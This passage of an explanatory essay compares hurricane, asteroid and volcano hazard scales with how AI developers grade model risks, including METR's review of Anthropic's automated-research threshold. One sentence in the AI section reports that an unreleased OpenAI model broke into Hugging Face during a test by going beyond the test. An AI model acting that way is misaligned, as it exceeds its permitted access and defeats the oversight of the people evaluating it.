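- If two hazards share a grade of 3 or more and the third is lower, the final category is one higher than the shared grade.
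- The final category is 6 if at least two hazards rate 5, or if two rate 4 and the other rates 5.

Florence reached land with winds of about 92 miles per hour, which rate 1. Its surge of 11 feet rates 4, and its 36 inches of rain rate 5. The highest grade is 5, so the final category must be at least 5. No two grades match, so the second rule has no effect. The third rule requires a second 5 or a second 4, and the wind rates only 1, so Florence is a 5. About two more feet of surge would have made it a 6.

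The table gives the published results for six storms, each at the landfall where it was most severe.

| Storm | Wind | Surge | Rain | Saffir-Simpson category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison (2001) | 0 | 1 | 5 | Tropical storm | 5 |
| Florence (2018) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ike (2008) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Katrina (2005) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Irma (2017) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
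| Michael (2018) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The new number fits Katrina and Ike much better, but the same table illustrates the NHC's objection. Allison and Irma are both 5s, yet Allison was dangerous almost entirely because of its rain, and Irma because of its wind and surge. Of the 216 ways to combine three grades from 0 to 5, 85 come out as a 5 under these rules, so someone who hears only the final number can't tell which combination produced it.

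Bloemendaal and colleagues rated 90 landfalls on several hazards instead of wind alone. The category rose for 63 of them and stayed the same for the other 27. Fourteen storms reached category 5 or 6, compared with only two in category 5 on wind alone. Putting more storms in the top categories may improve warnings, or it may make those categories seem ordinary.

Sixteen of the 20 costliest US storms from 1996 to 2018 rate 3 or higher on the new scale. This is not a fully independent test, because the designers used some of the same disasters to decide where the surge and rain grades should begin. They also acknowledge that these grades have a weaker basis than Saffir's wind categories, which rested on research into damage. No equivalent research existed for surge and rain, so they fixed the top and bottom grades and spaced the others evenly between them.

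Under the new scale, Sandy rates only a 2 at landfall, although its surge near New York would have rated a 5 by itself, so the designers want forecasters to publish different categories for different places. That would help, but a map of local ratings is quite different from the single number that Collins says people use.

Bloemendaal and colleagues also recommend announcing the separate grades when one hazard dominates. Both camps therefore want people to know whether to expect wind or water, but they disagree about whether there should also be an overall number that covers every hazard. Lakshmi Kantha, a scientist at the University of Colorado, suggested a compromise in Eos, with one index for the storm's intensity and others for the damage that wind or surge might do, all published at the same time.

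### The 2025 experiment

*An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to the new scale. Several of the researchers had helped to design the scale, but they published the study as a registered report. The journal accepted their hypotheses and methods in October 2024, before they collected the data, which left them little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

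The researchers recruited 4,000 people in US coastal states from Texas to Maine and showed each of them warnings for ten invented storms approaching the fictional Home City. Half the participants saw Saffir-Simpson categories and half saw the new ones. Every warning also gave the expected wind speed, surge height and rainfall. After each warning, participants named the main hazard, rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to leave, and chose ways to protect their home.

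| Result | Saffir-Simpson group | New-scale group |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correctly identified, out of 10 storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, four storms that the new scale rated at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate, two storms with equal categories | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Sandbags chosen, out of the same four higher-rated storms | 3.16 | 3.24 |

The new-scale group did far better at identifying the main hazard but still scored poorly, partly because the marking was strict. Some storms had two equally serious hazards, but only one answer counted as correct. With more flexible marking, the average score for all participants doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the new-scale group still scored higher.

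The gain in evacuation intention was much smaller, about 0.2 points. Both groups' ratings were already close to the maximum of 5 for these storms, probably because 31 inches of rain sounds alarming under any label. One of the four storms was a clear example of the Florence problem, with a Saffir-Simpson category of 1 and a new category of 5.

Mol and colleagues expected no difference for the two storms with equal categories. Instead, the new-scale group was 0.4 points less willing to leave, a drop about twice as large as the gain for the more dangerous storms. They explain this by saying that people who read "8 feet" of surge without a grade imagine something terrible, while those who see that it is a category 2 surge relax. This may be a benefit if it prevents needless evacuations, but it may also be a serious drawback, because one of these storms was a category 3, the level at which many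 people say they would leave. The experiment can't show which, because whether people should leave depends on their house's height and distance from the sea, and Home City has no real houses.

The sandbag result was inconclusive. The difference was in the expected direction, but its p-value of 0.009 missed the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. A further analysis across all ten storms found that higher rain and surge grades increased the use of sandbags more in the new-scale group. Mol and colleagues conclude that people make "better informed and more appropriate decisions" with the new scale. The evidence supports "better informed" well, but answers about imaginary storms don't establish that the decisions were "more appropriate", especially since willingness to leave went up for some storms and down for others.

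A larger problem with using the experiment to support a combined number is that the new-scale group saw a grade for every hazard as well as the overall category. For Storm Psi, their warning put the wind in category 3, the rain in category 5 and the surge in category 1, so they could find the main hazard by picking the largest number. They could not have identified the rain from the overall 5 alone. The improvement in identifying hazards is therefore good evidence for separate ratings, which is roughly what the NHC had wanted.

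The evacuation results are harder to interpret. People may have left because the overall 5 or 6 frightened them, or the 5 for rainfall may have been enough. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one shown only the combined number and one shown only the three grades.

Collins told StateScoop in August 2025 that her team had contacted the NHC about adopting the scale and had not heard back. The official category still measured only wind in June 2026, when *Should hurricanes be rated differently?*, by the Houston meteorologist Yanez (2026), called for a change.

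### One grade for an AI model, or several?

AI developers have moved in the direction the NHC recommends. Anthropic no longer gives each model a single AI Safety Level. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it now rates each area of danger separately. The main exception is the European Union's systemic-risk class, a single legal label for a model whichever danger it poses.

OpenAI's first framework also had an overall grade, equal to the highest grade in any area. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o medium overall because it was borderline medium for persuasion, although it was low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. A reader who saw only "medium" might well have thought of weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, and the same test results would have made GPT-4o low overall on the three remaining areas.

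A headline grade would also be of little use to the people who have to respond. If a model is dangerous in biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA need to screen orders more carefully. If it is dangerous in cybersecurity, software maintainers have to fix flaws faster. A risk of losing control of the model concerns every firm that lets the model operate its computers. Rapid progress in automated AI research gives governments less time before a stronger model arrives.

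Suppose a developer graded these four areas from 0 to 5 and published only the highest grade. Model A, with a 5 for cybersecurity and 1s elsewhere, would get the same published grade as model B, with a 5 for biology and 1s elsewhere. If A's successor also reached 5 for biology, its published grade would not change, even though a new group of people would have reason to worry. A rule like the one for hurricanes would raise the grade to 6, but readers could not tell from the 6 that biology was the reason. Averaging would be even worse, because model A would get a 2.

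Separate grades also have a weakness, because they don't show how hazards can make each other worse. Heavy rain floods a town more deeply when a storm surge stops the rivers from draining, and Bloemendaal and colleagues admit that their scale does not capture this. In AI, skill at hacking makes a model that ignores its instructions much harder to contain. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during a test had to be capable of the break-in and also had to go beyond the test. Moderate grades for cybersecurity and for loss of control could therefore add up to a serious danger. Adding a point for every pair of high grades would be a crude remedy, and evaluators would do better to test the combination directly and report what they find.

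Anyone who gives an overall grade also assumes that a 5 in one area is about as bad as a 5 in another. OpenAI has a rough common standard, because its definition of severe harm applies to every area it tracks, but there is no such standard across companies. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which Astra got OpenAI's highest grade.

Collins's argument still applies, because journalists and ministers will probably reduce four grades to one whether or not developers want them to. The best answer is to publish all the grades and name the hazard with the highest one. OpenAI used the form "Critical for cybersecurity" for Astra. It is only two words longer than "Critical", and a hospital's IT department can see from it that the warning concerns them.

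## What happens at a threshold and at the top of a scale?

Even a grade that covers a single hazard, such as wind or cyberattacks, has thresholds. A hurricane with winds of 110 miles per hour is a category 2, and one with winds of 111 is a category 3, which officially makes it a "major" hurricane. The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so the extra mile per hour adds less than 2%. Within category 3, the force grows by 35% from the bottom of the range to the top.

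### Whole numbers or decimals?

Hurricane forecasters estimate winds in steps of five knots, or nearly six miles per hour, and round the published figure to the nearest five miles per hour. Near the boundary between Categories 2 and 3, they can publish only 110 or 115 mph, so the smallest change they report is enough to move a storm from one category to the other.

As Hurricane Irene approached North Carolina in August 2011, its winds fell from 115 to 110 miles per hour, and the National Hurricane Center lowered it from category 3 to 2. Kantha (2013), in *Classification of hurricanes*, called such downgrades "ill-advised". He correctly calculated that Irene's intensity had fallen by less than 9%. He feared that the lower number would make some people complacent about a storm that was still enormous, but he had no evidence of how residents reacted.

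Kantha would replace the categories with (V / 74)², where V is the wind speed in miles per hour and 74 is the speed at which a tropical storm becomes a hurricane. Over four days, Hurricane Irene's ratings would have been 2.4, 2.2, 1.3 and 1.0, instead of 3, 2, 1 and 1.

He expected the public to adapt easily, because earthquake magnitudes already have decimals. But the numbers would also change meaning. Category 3 begins at about 2.25 on Kantha's index, so someone who has learned to leave home for a Category 3 might stay for a storm rated 2.4. Interpolating between the existing category boundaries would avoid this, and Irene would then have gone from 3.2 to 2.9.

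The main argument for whole numbers is that people understand them. Chris Davis, a hurricane specialist, told Eos that the challenge was to devise a replacement as easy to follow as the present scale. Officials also have reason to want a few stable classes, because emptying a hospital is a yes-or-no decision and the plan for it has to name a cut-off long before the storm. If forecasters published only decimals, each county would have to pick its own cut-off, and evacuation plans would still change abruptly at that point. The published wind speed already gives most of the detail that a decimal would add, so it is better to keep the category and always print the speed beside it.

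### The 2012 boundary change

Rounding once forced forecasters to publish wrong wind speeds. A storm with winds of 115 knots was in category 4. That speed is 132.3 miles per hour, which rounds to 130, but 130 was in category 3. Forecasters had to publish 135 so that the storm's category was the same in both units. A similar conflict arose in kilometres per hour at the upper end of category 4.

The National Weather Service solved both problems by widening category 4 by one mile per hour at each end, from 131–155 mph to 130–156 mph (*Minor Modification of Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Thresholds Effective May 15, 2012*, 2012). The change does not alter the category of any recorded or future storm, because none of the five-knot steps falls between the old and new boundaries.

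The Weather Service could promise this because it knew every value its forecasters might assign. An AI developer that rewords a capability threshold could give similar reassurance by saying how it would have rated each of its earlier models under the new wording.

### A split verdict on an asteroid

Two teams can assign different hazard levels even when their estimates nearly agree. When three centres first calculated the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, their figures were all near 0.05% and within 20% of one another, according to Borzych. The two European centres had slightly higher figures and rated the asteroid 1 on the Torino scale, while NASA's centre rated it 0. For an impact of 10 megatons, which is close to this asteroid's likely energy, the threshold between the two levels is about 0.045%, so centres with figures of 0.042% and 0.050% would publish different levels.

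NASA's centre moved to level 1 two days later, and the disagreement caused no public confusion. But astronomers may have missed some observations because of the wait. Specialists who measure an asteroid's size and composition don't routinely watch the risk lists, so they depend on somebody alerting them. The Goldstone radar in California might have been able to observe 2024 YR4 until 29 December, the day NASA's centre raised its rating. Astronomers at an infrared telescope in Hawaii had until 2 January to observe the asteroid, but they had not heard about it.

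NASA has since tested automatic alerts at level 1. When centres disagree, it would make sense to send the alert as soon as any centre's rating reaches that level, since a needless email does almost no harm. In this case, that rule would have given the radar team up to two more days.

In January the odds approached 1%, a more important threshold because several organisations have agreed to act at that figure. NASA's centre put the odds at 0.5%, while the European centres estimated 0.89% and 0.99%. The highest estimate was still below the threshold, although 0.99% and 1% are practically equivalent as evidence.

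### What the 1% line triggers

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, agreed in 2017 on three thresholds for acting on a potential near-Earth object (NEO) impact. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets them out.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
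| Authorities on the ground begin to prepare | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies begin to plan missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The document gives a reason for each threshold. The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people too readily and warning them too late, and individuals and governments can understand it. Preparations on the ground start only at 10% because planners need to know roughly where the object would fall. The 20-metre limit is low because an object of about 18 metres did so much damage at Chelyabinsk. None of these figures marks a natural break, and 0.8% might have worked as well as 1%.

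When the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1%, NASA notified its own leaders and other US agencies on 28 January 2025. The warning network informed the United Nations on 29 January, and the UN's space office told member states on 30 January. NASA's rule for such notices was eight years old, which probably helped, because a new US administration had taken office on 20 January and did not know the procedure.

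The same crossing raised the asteroid to Torino 3, which means it "merits" the attention of the public and officials. That wording is hard to defend at the boundary, because nobody can show that a 1.1% chance merits attention and a 0.9% chance doesn't. A threshold that triggers a duty is easier to defend. The duty to send the letter has to start at some probability, and the parties chose that probability before they knew which asteroid it would apply to. Reviewers can also check afterwards whether the warnings came too late or too often. Critics have less reason to accuse the official who sends a warning of spreading panic, because she is following a rule.

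The duty should still be in proportion to the evidence. Asteroid 2024 YR4 also met every condition for mission planning, but the space agencies postponed the planning until the spring, which they could do because the criteria are recommendations. The delay was reasonable because a space mission is expensive and the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting, whereas a letter is cheap enough to send automatically.

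### The case for a category 6

The highest level of a scale often has no upper limit. Category 5 covers all hurricane winds of 157 miles per hour or more. *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) says this made sense in the 1970s, because the combined wind, surge and rain of a category 5 storm were expected to flatten any building. It makes less sense for a scale that measures only wind. Hurricane Patricia's winds peaked at 215 miles per hour in 2015, exerting nearly 90% more force than winds at the bottom of category 5.

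Wehner and Kossin examined a hypothetical category 6 for winds above 192 miles per hour. They counted 197 category 5 storms worldwide from 1980 to 2021, and five would have qualified, all in the last nine years of that record. The five were Patricia and the Pacific typhoons Haiyan (2013), Meranti (2016), Goni (2020) and Surigae (2021). Haiyan killed more than 6,300 people in the Philippines.

The researchers also calculated the maximum wind speed that ocean heat could sustain. The chance that conditions would allow a category 6 storm was 2.6 times as high in the second half of their 40-year record as in the first. With 2°C of warming since pre-industrial times, the risk would rise by about half near the Philippines and double in the Gulf of Mexico. They have good evidence that the strongest storms are getting stronger, but they warn against taking the climate models' projections too literally.

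However, a small shift in the proposed boundary would change which storms qualify. *Dial it up to Category 6?* (Borenstein, 2024) lists all four typhoons at 195 miles per hour, one five-knot step above the line. If the line were one step higher, only Patricia would qualify. Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour, would have stayed in category 5.

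Several specialists told Borenstein they saw no need for another category. Jamie Rhome, by then deputy director of the NHC, said category 5 already stands for "catastrophic damage" from wind. Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane scientist at MIT, thought the case for changing the scale was strong but doubted it would happen, because officials know that water does most of the damage.

Kim Wood, an atmospheric scientist, fears that a sixth hurricane category would "inflate the scale" and lead people to pay even less attention to deadly storms in the lower categories (Scientific American, *Is It Time to Classify Hurricanes as Category 6?*, 2025).

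An extra level is worth having if somebody would act differently when a storm reached it. The NHC's damage descriptions suggest that few people would, because the NHC expects most of the affected area to be uninhabitable for weeks or months after either a category 4 or a category 5 storm. Engineers and insurers who need to distinguish between 160 and 215 miles per hour can use the wind speed. Wehner and Kossin themselves wanted to raise awareness of the growing risk, and wrote that they were not proposing to change the scale. They thought any change should wait for research into how the public would respond.

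### Anthropic's research threshold

AI developers have to draw similar lines with much poorer measurements. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its inconclusive biology tests were an example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is near a threshold but may or may not have passed it. Estimates of a hurricane's wind speed are uncertain too, but forecasters know that the margin of error is a few knots. Most capability thresholds have no unit for stating such a margin.

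Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because part of it is a number. Zinner quotes the policy, under which a model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company can "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast, making two years of normal progress in one. Automation, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself.

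Even with a numerical threshold, it was hard to tell when Anthropic had crossed it. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed.

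Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

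The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

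Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in a revised prospectus for its stock market flotation. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the prospectus refers to the pace of the whole company, while the card assesses a single model.

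There was good reason to act on expectation, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. The prospectus acknowledges that Anthropic had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

But outsiders can't evaluate the forecast. The prospectus doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them, because Anthropic removed material that it said could speed up its competitors.

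The consequences of meeting Anthropic's threshold are also less definite than a letter to the United Nations. The company's plans include keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. They also include ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

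### Making the edge safer

One remedy is to set the threshold well below the level that would be dangerous. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to act when a model adds substantially to a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer can't withdraw such a model after releasing it.

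They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range. METR's upper figure of 3 is one and a half times its central estimate of 2. If the range always had that shape, Anthropic would have to act when its best estimate reached 1.33, because the upper end would then be at the threshold of 2. This would produce more false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to measure carefully, because a narrower range would let them go further before acting. The 1.33 mark is also a cutoff, but a mistake there matters less because the danger is further away. Where there is no unit of measurement, a margin such as "halfway to an expert" may be as ambiguous as the threshold it replaces.

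Thresholds based on expected capability need a stated probability, because to "expect" something ordinarily means to think it more likely than not. If the asteroid network had waited until it expected an impact, it would never have warned anyone about 2024 YR4. A developer could instead agree to act when it sees, for example, a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous capability within six months. It should also publish the estimate so that others can later check how accurate its forecasts were.

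Independent measurement would help too, though it can't make a borderline case clear. The three asteroid centres disagreed about a rating even though they used the same public observations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR takes donations but accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and had the right to redact its findings. Even so, the public learned from METR that the factor had been 1.97, which is much more informative than "less than 2". A second evaluator with the same data would show how much of the result depends on METR's methods.

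The top of an AI scale needs attention before a model reaches it. OpenAI's highest grade is Critical, so a successor to Astra ten times better at breaking into computers would get the same grade. Anthropic's research threshold likewise doesn't distinguish doubling the pace of research from increasing it tenfold. Safeguards for such models are hard to specify far in advance, which is why Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined.

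A developer could still write down the trigger and the decision it would require, and leave the technical details for later. For example, it could commit its board to decide within 30 days of a fourfold acceleration whether training should continue, and to publish the reasons. The asteroid agencies did something similar when they set a 10% chance of impact as the threshold for preparations on the ground. Asteroid 2024 YR4 never came near that threshold, but the rule was already in place in case the odds kept rising.

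## How well do volcano alert levels warn, and who relies on them?

Volcano observatories have changed alert levels hundreds of times since 1990, and researchers have compared those changes with the volcanoes' later activity. In about four eruptions out of five, the warning came too late or not at all. Officials, airlines and tour companies have still relied on the levels. People who rely on an AI developer's rating are in a similar position, except that the developer also owns the system it rates.

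### From one airliner to a world standard

Volcanologists gained confidence in short-term warnings at Mount St. Helens. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) reports that the new observatory there accurately warned of 19 out of 21 explosions between 1980 and 1986, some of them three weeks ahead. In 1985, a United Nations report proposed one of the first sets of alert stages. Each stage had its warning signs, an approximate time until the eruption and a suggested response.

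The colour code that aviation authorities now use around the world began with a near-disaster in Alaska. Redoubt Volcano, 180 kilometres from Anchorage, started erupting on 14 December 1989. The next day a Boeing 747 flew into its ash cloud 280 kilometres from the volcano, and all four engines lost power. The aircraft fell more than 3.5 kilometres before the crew restarted them, and it landed with over $80 million of damage.

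The Alaska Volcano Observatory introduced a four-colour alert system on 8 February 1990 (Guffanti and Miller, 2013, *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation*). Green meant that a volcano was in its normal state, and yellow that it was restless. Orange meant that a small ash eruption was expected or confirmed, and red that a large one was. The scientist in charge wrote at the time that when he put the idea to a staff meeting of perhaps 30 specialists, it "almost immediately ballooned to a 6 x 6 matrix (!)". The observatory went back to four colours after the meeting.

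The International Civil Aviation Organization endorsed the code in 1997 and later simplified it. The boundary between orange and red had been a plume height of 25,000 feet, because most North Pacific flights cruise above that. The organization's experts dropped the figure in 2004, since ash can damage an aircraft at any height. They also left out the time limits that Alaska had added, such as red for an eruption expected within 24 hours, because those limits were unlikely to fit volcanoes elsewhere.

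The code suits aviation because airlines face a simple decision and precautions cost them little. At orange, an airline can load extra fuel or arrange another airport in case the flight has to divert. At red, it can fly around the ash or cancel. Some Alaskan volcanoes have no instruments on the ground, so the observatory lists them as "unassigned" instead of green because nobody can tell whether they are quiet.

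As unrest grew at Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists drew up a five-level scheme to simplify what they told local officials. They later extended it to Mayon, Taal and other volcanoes, with separate criteria for each, according to *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014).

### One national standard or a local fit?

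By the early 2000s the US Geological Survey was running three different alert systems. In 2006 it replaced them with one standard for all five of its observatories. The standard gives people on the ground a word (normal, advisory, watch or warning) and aviation a colour. The two usually change together, but a large mudflow with little ash can be a "warning" on the ground and only orange for aircraft.

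An eruption of Mount Spurr in 1992 shows why the separation helps. On 18 August the Alaskan observatory lowered the volcano's rating from red to orange because the explosive phase had ended. That was the right message for pilots, but it confused residents of Anchorage, where ash kept falling for another three hours.

A common standard lets federal agencies, airlines and journalists learn one vocabulary, but it discards local detail. Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues, in *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)*, studied all five observatories and concluded that social, political and economic pressures had driven the change more than the scientific needs of any region. They found the standard hard to apply because volcanic hazards differ in reach and speed, and communities and local institutions differ too. Fearnley's doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert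 level system* (2011), added that the observatories applied the standard in different ways. A "watch" in Hawaii may therefore reflect a slightly different judgement from a "watch" in Alaska.

Observatories do much of the work of adapting alert levels to local needs by telephone. When a US observatory changes a level, its staff first call a set list of agencies, who can ask what the instruments show and why the level changed. From 93 interviews with scientists and users, Fearnley and Beaven found that the level makes people aware that something is happening, while these conversations help them understand it and respond. Mexico has tried another compromise at Popocatépetl, with seven levels for the authorities and three colours for the public.

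New Zealand had good reason to standardise further, because a single observatory monitors all its volcanoes and many of the same officials would respond to any of them. Until 2014, though, it used two tables, one for frequently active volcanoes and one for volcanoes that might reawaken. For *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (2014), Potter, Jolly and colleagues interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the levels, and Potter spent three years observing the scientists at work.

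They found a serious flaw in the table for active volcanoes. It had only one level for unrest, and Ruapehu, which has ski fields, and White Island were already at that level. One scientist complained that there was "nowhere to go until it erupts". The scientists also published more detailed bulletins, but some users told Potter that they often skipped a bulletin if the level had not changed, so they could have missed a forecast of an imminent eruption.

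New Zealand's revised system of July 2014 merged the tables and added a level 2 for moderate to heightened unrest. Many of the scientists and users also wanted the levels to include a forecast. The designers left it out because a forecast needs a time limit that would suit every volcano, and because scientists feared losing credibility if a predicted eruption didn't happen. Seventeen participants ranked five possible foundations for the levels and put current activity first and risk last, apparently because risk is so uncertain. New Zealand therefore kept a scale based on what scientists could determine most reliably, although officials also wanted to know what would happen next.

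### The record of 194 eruptions

Winson's team, which included Chris Newhall, one of the two designers of the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), examined 194 eruptions from 1990 to 2013 at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries. For each eruption, they traced the alert level from 30 days before it began until it ended.

| Result | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It never rose | 75 | 39% |
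| Too late | It rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was high enough at the start | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count the "almost" and "timely" cases as appropriate, which gives a success rate of 19%, "a disconcertingly low number" in their words. They also give a figure of 55%, which is based on a different count.

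No eruption followed a third of the alerts that observatories issued. Magma often rises and then stalls underground, so an observatory that raises the level and later lowers it may have described the volcano correctly. Winson and colleagues read the reports on these episodes and judged the alerts appropriate. Their percentages imply about 59 such alerts, which, added to the 119 eruptions for which the level rose at some point, makes a total of 178. If the 59 are counted with the 38 appropriate alerts before eruptions, 97 of the 178 alerts were appropriate, or about 55%.

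The 55% figure leaves out the 75 missed eruptions, because they had no alert to judge. Including them lowers the result to 97 out of 253, or 38%. An observatory could also raise its score on the 55% measure by issuing more alerts, as long as reviewers accepted them. For a family deciding whether the absence of an alert means they are safe, the relevant figure is 19%. For a family that has just heard the level rise, it is more useful to know that 38 of the 97 alerts, or about two in five, preceded an eruption, which is ample reason to prepare to leave.

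Most alert level systems are not presented as forecasts, so it is a little unfair to judge them that way. Under New Zealand's old table, a frequently active volcano already at level 1 could not be raised further until it erupted, so its eruption would count as missed or too late however well scientists had understood the volcano. The 19% therefore partly reflects the design of the scales. But people use the levels as warnings, and as warnings they have a bad record.

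Alerts were better for larger eruptions. About 30% of the alerts for eruptions of VEI 3 or more were appropriate, while only 3% of the alerts for smaller eruptions were fully timely. Observatories also did better at volcanoes with closed vents (29%), where magma has to break rock on its way up, than at volcanoes with open vents (15%), which erupt often and with less warning. Some small steam explosions have no detectable build-up. Okmok, in Alaska, showed warning signs for less than five hours before a major eruption in 2008, and the observatory did not detect them.

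Alerts were appropriate much more often at volcanoes with more instruments. At volcanoes with basic monitoring, meaning one or two seismometers within 10 kilometres and some other measurements, 14% of alerts were appropriate. With three or four seismometers nearby and better measurements of gas and ground movement, the share was 43%. Observatories missed or were late for at least 80% of eruptions at volcanoes that had no instruments on them. These comparisons are between different volcanoes, and Winson and colleagues had to use the latest information about each monitoring network, although the network may have improved since the eruption. The size of the gap still suggests that more instruments would help.

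They also blamed caution. Premature alerts were so much rarer than missed or late ones that they thought observatories should raise levels more readily, even while the science is uncertain. That would give warning of more eruptions but also cause more false alarms, and their data cannot show how those would affect the public.

### Papale's objection

Paolo Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's national institute for geophysics and volcanology, saw that advice as evidence of a deeper problem. In his 2017 paper *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, he argued that scientists at dangerous volcanoes near cities should stop setting alert levels.

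The first of his two complaints was that levels imply more knowledge than anyone has. A volcano does not move through four or five distinct states, and the criteria for changing levels rely on vague words such as "slight", "elevated" and "imminent". A scientist who announces level 3 appears to know what is happening underground, but may only be able to give a wide range of probabilities.

Alert levels also turn scientists into "de facto decision-makers". If a town plans to evacuate at level 4, whoever declares level 4 has ordered an evacuation that will disrupt lives and hurt businesses. Volcanologists aren't trained to weigh those consequences, and in most countries nobody has given them the authority to do so.

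Good evidence supports this second complaint. Potter found that some New Zealand scientists hesitated to vote for a higher level when they expected officials to overreact, while others voted for it to prompt a response. In Indonesia in 2013, scientists kept Sinabung below the highest level even when its ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were at risk. They raised it to the highest level only when a lava dome was likely to collapse. That may have been a wise way to match evacuations to the danger, but it means the level reflected a decision about people as well as the state of the volcano.

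Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities and officials to decide what to do about them. He cites a rule from Warner Marzocchi and Gordon Woo, under which an evacuation is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

- *p* is the probability of an eruption.
- *C* is the cost of evacuating.
- *L* is the loss, including deaths, if the volcano erupts and nobody has left.

Suppose an evacuation costs $20 million and an eruption without one would cost $2 billion. The threshold for evacuating is then a 1% probability of eruption. Officials who evacuate at exactly that probability will be right to do so, even though about 99 of every 100 evacuations will not be followed by an eruption. Volcanologists can estimate the probability, but putting a price on lives and livelihoods is a political decision. The same arithmetic explains why Papale exempts aviation and thinly populated areas. When acting costs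 almost nothing compared with the possible loss, even a tiny probability justifies it, so a crude colour code is enough.

Fearnley and Beaven disagree that the two roles can be kept apart. In their account, scientists cannot explain a danger usefully without knowing what officials have to decide, and officials will not trust a number if they had no part in working out what information it should convey. They want scientists and officials to agree on the levels openly. They also suggest that Papale's view may reflect his work at a research institute, whereas US observatories have a duty to serve the public. Their interviews all come from the US system, so their evidence has a similar limit.

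Officials also need something they can act on quickly. One New Zealand user wanted "a one or a two liner with a very clear basic description", but another would ignore the alert level table and call a scientist. A duty officer can follow "level 3: close the road" much more easily than a probability distribution, and the plan is easier to rehearse.

Papale would let officials keep alert levels as triggers if they set the thresholds themselves, so the disagreement is narrower than it first seems. The best arrangement is probably for officials to agree on the triggers with scientists before a crisis, make the final choice of acceptable risk themselves, and publish the scientists' probability beside the level. Publishing probabilities would make it easier to see how little the scientists knew and to check their forecasts later, though it would not make eruptions easier to foresee.

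### Whakaari, December 2019

From 2008, Whakaari Management Limited licensed tour companies to lead visitors across the crater floor of Whakaari/White Island. On 9 December 2019, the volcano was at alert level 2, which the 2014 revision had created to signal heightened unrest before an eruption. The tours went ahead, and the volcano erupted while visitors were on the island, killing 22 people. Another 25 were seriously injured, according to the law firm Russell McVeagh.

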